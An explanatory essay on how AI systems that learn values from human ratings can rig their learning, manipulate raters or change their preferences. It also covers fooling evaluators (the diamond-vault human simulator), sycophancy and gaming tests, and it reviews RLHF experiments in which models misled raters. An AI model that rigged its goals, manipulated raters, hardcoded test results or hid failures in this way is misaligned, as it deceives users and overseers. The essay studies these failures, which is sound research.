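The prosecutor in the courtroom example chooses evidence to win verdicts. An AI that is still learning what people value can gain more than favourable ratings by choosing the evidence, because the ratings also determine what it aims for afterwards. If some values are easier to satisfy than others, the AI scores better by learning the easier ones.

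### Leading pictures

Suppose an AI plans towns for a rater who wants either quiet towns or lively ones. At the start, the AI considers both equally likely. It is better at building lively towns, so it can earn 10 if it learns that she wants those, but only 4 if it learns that she wants quiet ones. It shows her pictures, takes her vote and adopts the result as its goal. With neutral pictures she votes for lively towns half the time. The AI could also show sunny festivals next to empty streets in the rain, and with these leading pictures she votes for lively towns 90% of the time. Its expected scores are

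$$\text{neutral: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7, \qquad \text{leading: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4.$$

It therefore shows her the leading pictures, all of which may be genuine photographs.

The AI's score of 9.4 is based on whichever values it ends up with, which may not be hers. Suppose neutral pictures always reveal what she wants. With leading pictures, she always votes for a lively town if she wants one, and does so 80% of the time even if she wants a quiet one. A town of the wrong kind is worth 0 to her. Neutral pictures then give her 7 points on average, while leading ones give her 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 5.4. Leading her raises the AI's score by 2.4 points and lowers the town's average value to her by 1.6.

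### Rigging and influence

Rigging means choosing actions or questions that push the learned values in a predictable direction. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave it a formal definition. They consider an AI that learns its values and acts on them in the same run. Let $h$ be the complete history of the run, meaning everything the AI did and observed. Each candidate value $R$ assigns a score $R(h)$ to every possible history, and the learning process assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to every candidate. The AI picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

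$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)\Big].$$

In this formula, the candidates score the history, and the history also determines how much each candidate counts. The AI can therefore raise its score either by producing a history that the candidates score highly or by shifting weight to the candidates that score it highly.

A learning process is unriggable if the AI's behaviour makes no difference to the learned values on average. Formally, the average of the candidates themselves,

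$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R\Big],$$

must be the same for every policy, from any point in the run onwards. The town planner's process fails this test, because the average is half "lively" and half "quiet" with neutral pictures but nine tenths "lively" with leading ones.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right values must depend only on facts that the AI can discover but not change. If $w$ stands for a way the world might be, and $P(R \mid w)$ is the probability that $R$ is right in that world, then

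$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_w P(R \mid w)\, P(w \mid h).$$

The AI's actions affect how much it finds out about $w$, but not what $w$ is. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference between uninfluenceable and riggable learning processes with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so it scores 10 and medicine scores 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

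If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the process, because when the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which parent the child asked. In that case, no fact about the world makes one answer right.

An AI can also do harm by influencing the learning process without rigging it. In another of their examples, an AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. It normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. Yet the AI reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

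### Worse by every candidate value

A rigging AI may even choose a policy that is worse by every value it might learn. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother takes a point off the score whichever career turns out to be right:

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child learns | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
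| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better for both a banker and a doctor. The child asks the mother anyway, because a score of 9 as a banker is higher than a score of 1 as a doctor. Likewise, the town planner would give up as much as 2.4 points, under either value, to be able to show leading pictures.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can't happen in an unriggable process. For each candidate, there is a number below every score the better policy can get and above every score the worse one can get. Both policies lead on average to the same mix of candidates, so these numbers have the same average under both. The better policy scores above that average and the worse one below it, so the AI picks the better one.

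They also prove a partial converse. If a process is riggable, its candidates can be replaced with others, keeping the structure of the process, so that the AI chooses a policy that is worse than another according to all the new candidates. Rigging therefore doesn't always lead to this kind of sacrifice, but every riggable process can lead to it with some set of candidates.

They tested the ideas in a tiny grid world. A robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it learned its goal by visiting a parent. A robot that visited neither stayed evenly split between the goals. Each move took 0.1 off the score. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and compared this robot with another whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked:

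| Parents' answers in training | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Score by its own goal | Score by the correct goal | Other robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visit nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visit the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

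In the first row, the robot makes a pointless trip to get an answer that is always the same. In the second, it avoids both parents because either one would give it the less rewarding goal. The robot learned both behaviours by trial and error, though only in a toy world with 36 possible states.

The second robot's design is a general remedy. Designers choose a fixed way of gathering evidence, and the AI pursues the goal it would have learned that way, regardless of what it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a goal written in an envelope. An AI that must follow whatever somebody writes there in the next hour can write its own goal. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow what somebody would have written had nobody switched it on. The remedy requires the AI to work out what would have happened. It also conflicts with letting people correct the AI, because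 a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

Ordinary RLHF gives less opportunity for rigging than these examples do. The reward model is fixed before the policy starts training, so the policy usually gets no reward for its effect on the next reward model. The incentive to rig appears when an AI's score includes what happens after its values have changed, as it might for an assistant that keeps learning what its user wants.

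### Why correct updating removes the incentive

The town planner's mistake was to adopt the rater's vote as her values. It should have treated the vote as evidence. After leading pictures, a vote for lively towns is certain if she wants them and 80% likely if she doesn't, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she wants them is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 56\%.$$

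If she votes for quiet towns, the AI knows she wants quiet. Its belief in "lively" therefore rises to 56% nine times in ten and falls to 0% otherwise, which averages to the 50% it started with. The same rule restricted the prosecutor, but here the AI is in the judge's position, so it cannot choose pictures that push its own belief in a direction it foresees.

The AI now has an incentive to show neutral pictures instead of leading ones. After a vote for lively towns, building one is worth 5.56 on average, and after a vote for quiet ones, the AI builds a quiet town worth 4. So leading pictures are worth 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4, which is what the rater really gets. Neutral pictures are worth 7 because the AI learns more from them.

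For this to work, the AI needs to know how likely each vote is, given each thing she might want and each set of pictures. The crucial number here is the 80%. Suppose the AI knows from experience that leading pictures win 90% of votes, but believes that they sway a lover of quiet with probability $q$. It then expects

$$0.9 \times \frac{10}{1+q} + 0.1 \times 4$$

from showing them. This exceeds 7 only if $q$ is below about 36%, so even a poor model of the rater can be enough to remove the incentive. If $q$ is zero, the AI commits selection neglect itself, taking votes on chosen pictures at face value, and the expected score is 9.4 again.

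The danger arises when the AI predicts votes better than it interprets them. If it used the same wrong $q$ for both, it would expect leading pictures to win fewer votes, and never more than 7. It might still show them by accident and learn the wrong thing, but it would have no reason to seek them out. Trial and error can easily create this gap between prediction and interpretation, because it adapts the policy to the actual votes while the rule for interpreting them stays fixed.

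### Why ratings cannot identify the rater's mistakes

The AI cannot get the 80% from the votes alone, because the votes fit two explanations equally well. Leading pictures may have misled the rater, or she may always have wanted lively towns or been open to them, and dull neutral pictures kept her from noticing. The news case has the same problem, because people might hate mass killings and overlook the unreported ones, or hate only the reports and overlook nothing.

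Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They split a person into values $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the values and always produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

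Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values, and find that it favours the wrong answers. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

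- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and hates doing exactly what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But favouring simpler accounts also doesn't rule out the opposite of the sensible account, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and always picks what they want least, because reversing both the person's wants and how they choose adds almost nothing to the program's length.

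The possible damage is large. For any policy an AI adopts, at least one candidate value makes the policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The theorem applies to a learner with no assumptions beyond simplicity, and people clearly do better than that. They often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what counts as a plausible value or a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Designers would have to build in such assumptions or have people label examples. They could get labels by asking raters which of their votes were mistakes,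 but they would then need a further assumption about when to believe the answers.

### When the AI knows the rater's weaknesses

Correct updating needs a model of the rater's errors, and an AI with other aims could use the same model against her. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that match a user's preferences more or less closely, and five that play on irrational habits, such as cliffhangers. If $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_p$ are the distances between video and user on the two sets of features, the user watches to the end with probability

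$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}.$$

Watching a video is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else. A good match on irrational habits therefore leads the user to watch a video but doesn't increase its value to them.

A system that had full information about the user and maximised completed videos got about 77% of its videos watched to the end, but their average value to the user was about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got only about 46% watched to the end, but their average value was about +3.

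Gorman and Armstrong also tried systems that knew either the user's preferences or the user's irrational habits, and learned the other from what the user watched. The system that started with the preferences did less harm at first than the one that started with the habits. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and recommend teaching it values directly. But both systems moved towards −2.4 as they learned, so the difference was temporary. What the system maximised mattered more, since two systems with the same complete knowledge but different objectives produced −2.4 and +3. The model assumes that playing on irrational habits gives the user nothing, so it can illustrate the danger but not show how large it is.

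### Changing what the rater wants

So far, the rater has wanted the same kind of town whatever the AI showed her. But pictures of festivals might also give her a taste for lively towns. If the pictures only misinform her, she will be disappointed when she sees the town on an ordinary day. If they change what she wants, she will still be pleased with the town when she knows all the facts. Her votes can be the same in both cases. In the second case, she doesn't overestimate the town by her new values, although she would have called it worthless before she saw the pictures. The town then has two true values, one for the rater before the pictures and one for the rater after.

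In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases. Each person has a "cognitive state" that can change over time, and how they score the AI's actions depends on that state. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. His scores add up to 0 after two showings and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises their total over three or more showings will convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

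The cognitive state combines beliefs, preferences and emotions, so the model doesn't distinguish between misinforming Bob and changing what he wants. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether Bob would still want the material if he knew the facts. If he would, the AI changed what he wants, and if he wouldn't, it misinformed him.

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person if the person's cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition also includes good teaching and therapy. Influence in Armstrong and colleagues' sense instead concerns the values that the AI learns.

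Correct updating doesn't remove the incentive to change people. If the leading pictures really convert 80% of quiet-lovers, an AI that aims at whatever the rater ends up wanting is right to expect 9.4, and better reasoning only makes it better at converting her.

Designers could make the process uninfluenceable by aiming the AI at what the person wanted before it started, but Carroll and colleagues show that this causes other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI keeps him one and pulls him back if he drifts away. The AI may also change the person while serving the original wish. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, and the AI gets him to become one. He turns out to hate it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. Designers could instead aim the AI at what people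 would have wanted without it, which resembles the envelope remedy, but then the AI could never help anyone reach better values than they would have reached alone.

They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. They place standard RLHF close to judging everything by the person's final state, because raters score an answer after reading it. On this view, an AI gains by winning the rater over by any means, including flattery and hiding information. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if the person, in every state they could be in, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that test.

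Shortening the period over which the AI adds up scores helps in some cases and hurts in others. An AI that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it has a reason to serve clickbait, which gets a high score today and makes users distrust its recommendations later.

The scores alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the AI to persist past the first −100. They doubt that any formula will settle such cases, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

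## Whether the AI learns to do good or to look good

The AI that converts Bob and the AI that picks plan B both pursue whatever earns high scores, but training doesn't guarantee that an AI will have this aim. Training adjusts an AI until its behaviour scores well on the training examples, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour on those examples. An AI trained on ratings of photographs might come to care about the districts, the photographs, or something else that happened to coincide with high ratings. The difference shows only when the AI meets situations the training left out.

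### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond by running a vault full of sensors and machinery to illustrate the problem. Its predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. A reward model scores the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that lead to high scores. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

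To predict what a camera will show after somebody tampers with it, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. The designers therefore want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, and train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

At least two rules would do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds out from the predictor's computations where the diamond is and puts that into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, they reply as follows:

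| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a clumsy fake | An obvious fake | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

People can confidently label the first three kinds of case, so the training data consists of those. A million more of them would not help, because both rules get every one right. A learner that initially assigned the human simulator twice the probability of the direct translator would still do so after training.

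Perfect fakes would separate the rules, but somebody who only watches the video will label them "yes", and a few such labels count heavily. Suppose ten of 10,000 labels are mistakes of this kind. The human simulator predicts every label. A truth-telling rule can at best treat the ten as random slips with a chance of one in a thousand each, and it then gives the whole set of labels a probability of

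$$0.999^{9990} \times 0.001^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-35}.$$

A learner that weighed fit against simplicity in the standard Bayesian way would prefer the human simulator even if describing it took 110 more binary digits. Neural networks don't follow that formula exactly, but their training also rewards fitting the labels. If the ten mistakes were random, no rule could predict them and the human simulator would have no advantage.

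### Raters who know more

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to label the perfect fakes correctly. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, because the researchers want a method that works in the worst case.

The builder might have a human operator run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one of them. Viewers who didn't think of that one will be fooled, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets some labels wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for all hundred. That reporter gets the labels right, but it would still miss an attack based on some fact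 about transistors that no person understands.

The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people more about the world so that they can label more cases. The breaker replies that learning to predict something may take much less computation than learning to explain it. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to people. The predictor could then represent things that even the best-taught labeller doesn't know.

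People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. They could then predict the footage but not answer the question.

Better labels thus rule out simulators of badly informed people but not well-informed ones. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training also needs some pressure towards the direct translator that doesn't come from the labels. They say it isn't obvious whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator without that pressure, and they think direct translation may be the more natural way to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on.

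### What a proof adds

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one given the AI's own beliefs. A weather AI that has only temperature, rainfall and wind readings may honestly guess that the sun was shining and be wrong. They replace the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator, human or not, considers most likely.

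According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" AI is an evaluation simulator. A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that doesn't favour one robustly capable AI over another may still produce the evaluation simulator.

An AI is "robustly capable" if it scores as highly as possible on the training objective under all conditions. If the objective rewards the evaluator's mistakes, only an AI that reproduces them can get the top score. The first theorem is therefore about perfect learners, and a real system might never learn a rare or complicated mistake. The second theorem shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to methods that include some way of choosing between capable AIs, such as examining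 their internal workings.

### Errors with a pattern

In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Yudkowsky argues that real raters' errors are regular, predictable and easy to describe, so an AI can learn them. For example, many people would say that no sum is too high to save one child from leukaemia, although no health service could run on that principle. A system that learns faithfully from their answers will learn this mistake too.

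Neural networks cope well with bad labels when the errors are scattered, but Yudkowsky is talking about errors that agree with each other. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for each correct one, as long as the right digit is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. If the twenty are drawn at random from the ten digits, the right digit gets three labels on average and every other digit gets two. But if most 4s were labelled 9, the network would learn to call a 4 a 9.

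He doesn't predict in his list that an AI will pursue its ratings. He also holds that training hard on a precise objective needn't produce a system that pursues it, just as evolution selected people for spreading their genes and they invented contraception. If an AI does pursue its ratings, he considers that deadly, because it could also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters. If it doesn't, he thinks nobody knows how to make it care about any particular thing in the world, rather than its sensor readings. False beliefs get corrected when they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a value that matches the ratings in every training case and differs from them elsewhere. So evidence that AIs don't chase ratings wouldn't change his conclusion much, and he would need evidence that they reliably acquire good aims.

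Tyre argues in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that much of what looks good to raters is good, so training reinforces a mixture of doing good and looking good, and the AI should end up with some motivation to do good. That motivation would count against taking over the world to fake a few sensor readings. He also suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations might specify happiness in every respect that matters. He wouldn't mind if an AI trained on them decided that simulated people can be happy too. He would be horrified if it settled for unconscious puppets that act happy, but so many examples might rule that out.

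Wentworth replies that an AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. But an AI can have that concept without making it the target of its plans, and he expects heavy training on ratings to make the rating process the target instead. If designers managed to aim the AI at the concept, he thinks the result might be all right. So he and Tyre largely agree that the AI would understand happiness, but disagree about whether that understanding would guide its actions.

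### How honesty could lose

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from January 2026, describes how training could favour the rater's beliefs over the truth in one kind of system. Its example is a chatbot with three parts. An "actor" proposes replies, a "model" predicts how the user will respond, and a "critic" learns to predict the rating from the model's internal activity. The chatbot sends the replies that the critic scores highly.

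The critic could mark a reply down for contradicting what the model believes about the world, which would amount to valuing honesty, or for contradicting what the model thinks the user believes. The model probably makes both comparisons already, because both help it predict the user's response, so neither is much harder for the critic to pick up. But contradicting the user's beliefs better predicts a bad rating, because users give good ratings to falsehoods they believe and bad ratings to truths they reject. Training on each such rating weakens the critic's preference for honesty. The essay concludes that the critic would come to prefer replies that tell users what they believe, and that it might never learn to value honesty.

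The same holds for more general kinds of niceness. Whether the user will like a reply is a simpler idea than the reply's true value, and it predicts the rating better. The essay repeats Yudkowsky's warning against expecting an optimiser to find the solution a decent person would. Some biologists once believed that animals would restrain their breeding for the good of the group. But when a researcher selected insect populations for low numbers, the insects evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae.

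This argument is about a simplified design, and the essay warns that a real critic might learn something much messier than either comparison. It also notes that present language models have no separate critic and learn from human writing before anybody rates them, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. This effect may fade as developers do more reinforcement learning. The essay suggests keeping the AI from knowing about its raters and how its training works, or teaching it good values early and then stopping the critic's training before it learns to value reward.

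### From short tasks to long ones

Christiano and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disagreed about a related question in an online exchange from the time of GPT-3. People can quickly rate tasks that take a few minutes, but not a task such as reducing crime over ten years. An AI would therefore have to apply whatever aims it had learned on shorter tasks to the longer one.

Ngo expected that training on a wide range of instructions would produce a general motivation to follow instructions, which would carry over to long tasks without particularly favouring what is easy to measure. Christiano answered that an AI could just as well learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. He thought this was, if anything, the better defined of the two aims. Long tasks are equally unfamiliar under both aims, so their length is no reason to expect the AI to learn one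 rather than the other.

Ngo also argued that an AI early in training knows little about its raters and may not even have the concept of a reward, so it would more naturally learn to follow instructions. Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their work.

They also disagreed about what happens after training. Ngo distinguished the ratings used for training from the much more thorough scrutiny of an AI in use, which might occupy thousands of researchers for years. He argued that an AI never trained against that scrutiny has had no practice at fooling it, so if it does well there, it probably has the intended aim. Christiano replied that developers will keep the training methods whose products pass and drop the others, which is also a form of selection. He imagined training on ratings made after a week and checking the results after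 a year, even though people actually care about the next hundred years. Even then, he saw a significant chance of systems that work well for a year but not indefinitely.

The selection Christiano describes is weak, at least when measured in bits of information. Picking the best of eight training methods provides three bits, while a million yes-or-no ratings can provide up to a million. This supports Ngo's view if the AI has to learn by trial and error how to pass the later checks, but it matters less if the AI can work out what the checkers want to see.

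Neither of them was very confident. Christiano said he often argued with pessimists that the chance of a good generalisation was at least 25% or 50% if people really tried, and that he would also tell optimists it was at most 50% or 75%. He worried that testing could not settle which aim an AI had learned, because an AI with the wrong aim would also look good over long periods.

### Reward as a way of shaping habits

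Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, thinks much of this debate mistakenly assumes that a trained AI must want reward. In his view, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a designer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and carrying rubbish, because those were active at the time. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no reason to press it, since that would only train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. Similarly, people can choose to stay away from a drug they know would be intensely rewarding.

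Turner argues that selection equally favours all aims that go along with reward to the same degree, so keeping the systems that score highest does not specifically select for systems that want high scores. If an AI gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking rewards, goals and red things. The diamond example has the same structure, but Turner sees this as a reason to doubt that the bad aim will win.

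He has since given up part of the argument. He limited the 2022 version to one family of training algorithms, and it relied on an AI having no thoughts about reward early in training. He now accepts that language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, which also weakens Ngo's point about early training. Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may pick up from their reading the idea that smart AIs seek reward. He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning. (The chatbot in the January essay is a harder case for him, because it searches for replies that score highly with a critic built to predict reward.)

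But an AI can learn to hide atrocities without wanting high ratings. Turner distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from "specification gaming", in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a programming assistant may write the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem, and Turner says advanced models often do things like this. Similarly, an AI that got good ratings whenever it closed a road to journalists could learn the habit of closing roads. Wentworth objected that Turner, in describing how to train an AI that cares about diamonds, hadn't explained why it wouldn't game the specification. Turner's general answer is that designers should ask which habits each reward strengthens, not whether the rewards perfectly describe human values. Raters' mistakes still matter on this view, because a rater who can't see the closed road will strengthen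 the wrong habit.

### Imperfect values that are still humane

Turner also doubts that imperfect values must end in disaster. He believes his brother cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way, and that a future with his brother as a superintelligent dictator would still contain much that Turner values. If powerful optimisation destroyed everything that an AI's values failed to capture exactly, a future under his brother would be worthless to him.

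Turner wrote this up as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, who replies that affection between relatives evolved over many generations. Turner answers that this explains how the affection arose but not why it is robust. He accepts that Goodhart's curse would affect anyone who rated a trillion plans and took the top one, but says a sensible agent would know this and so would not choose that way.

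*What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests why people's good motives might persist. The theory it favours is that the human brain produces a negative reward when people merely imagine others disapproving, even if they are unlikely to be found out. This would make most people reluctant to lie even when they could get away with it. Nobody knows how to build this reaction into an AI. If the theory is right, the example of Turner's brother shows that imperfect values can be humane, but not that training on ratings would produce such values.

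The kind of imperfection also matters. Turner's brother may misjudge what Turner would enjoy, but he presumably doesn't consider a convincing picture of a happy Turner as good as Turner actually being happy. An AI that had learned to value good photographs would make that mistake.

### What would tell the rules apart

A tester can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator only in cases where the truth differs from what the rater would believe and the tester knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained on an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. The tester gives it code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI that learned to judge the code will call it faulty, while one that learned to predict the engineer's verdict will call it correct.

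A wrong answer isn't enough, because the AI may have missed the bug too. Christiano and colleagues require that the AI understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and know enough to see that the answer is wrong. The best sign that it knows enough is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. In the code example, it might predict that the program will crash on a certain input and still call the program correct. Even then, the AI may not be simulating anyone. A chatbot that says in Danish that it speaks no Danish may just be producing the most likely next sentence.

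A right answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. The tester knew about the bug, so an AI that simulates someone as well informed as the tester would report it too. The test rules out only AIs that simulate people who know less. When nobody understands the tampering, no tester has a right answer to check the AI's answer against.

Turner proposes a comparable test for reward-seeking, in which an AI chooses between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. He would call the AI a reward-seeker if, among other conditions, it chose the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task and nobody had instructed or deliberately trained it to do so. Mentioning reward in its written reasoning would not be enough, since "to get a higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well".

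Looking inside the AI could help to rule out ignorance. If the AI's internal activity represents the bug but its answer denies there is one, it didn't overlook the bug. Friedl and colleagues point to methods that try to predict a language model's beliefs, including "activation oracles" (2025), which are language models trained to explain the internal activity of neural networks. But they caution that an AI may have no beliefs that people can interpret, or may divide up the world so differently that a question about diamonds corresponds to nothing in the AI's concepts. Their own results are theorems, so they don't measure how much today's models know without reporting it. They would like to see this studied through experiments on models with deliberately hidden knowledge, where researchers can check whether a method finds it.

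## Experiments on trained systems

When an AI's report leaves out a failure, the reader can't tell why from the report alone. The AI may have missed the failure, training may have rewarded reports that left it out, or the AI may have decided to hide it. To show that the omission was an accident, researchers have to show that the AI didn't know about the failure. To show that training caused it, they have to compare the AI before and after training. Evidence that the AI decided to hide the failure has to come from its reasoning, which may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

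### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF, developed with DeepMind. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. About 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip.

The same work produced the robot hand that Lang and Forré use as an example. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it appeared to grasp the object but did not. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

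As in the news case, the camera was fixed and recorded the scene accurately, and the policy changed what happened in front of it. But the hand wasn't hiding any harm, and a few lines added to the scene were enough to reveal its real position. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happened. Nothing suggests that the policy had a concept of a rater, since trial and error could find a position that people rated well.

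### Wrong answers that sound right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes more convincing to real people. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters had the story but only three minutes to judge the answer, too little time to read a text of that length. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

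For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Raters in a pilot study had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward was close to how they checked programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34.

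| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results, reports that it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the untrained model's, and slightly longer on its programs, so they had not become careless. The overoptimisation curves turned down because people noticed that the outputs were getting worse,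 whereas these raters approved more of the model's outputs after training.

The trained model sometimes quoted only the parts of the story that supported its wrong answer, and sometimes it invented statistics. Its wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, although the model had never seen those tests in training. The programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the rater's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

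### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults in its set-up. The code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward arguments only on how right they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues trained a model with this code, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

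They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore did not explain the original fall.

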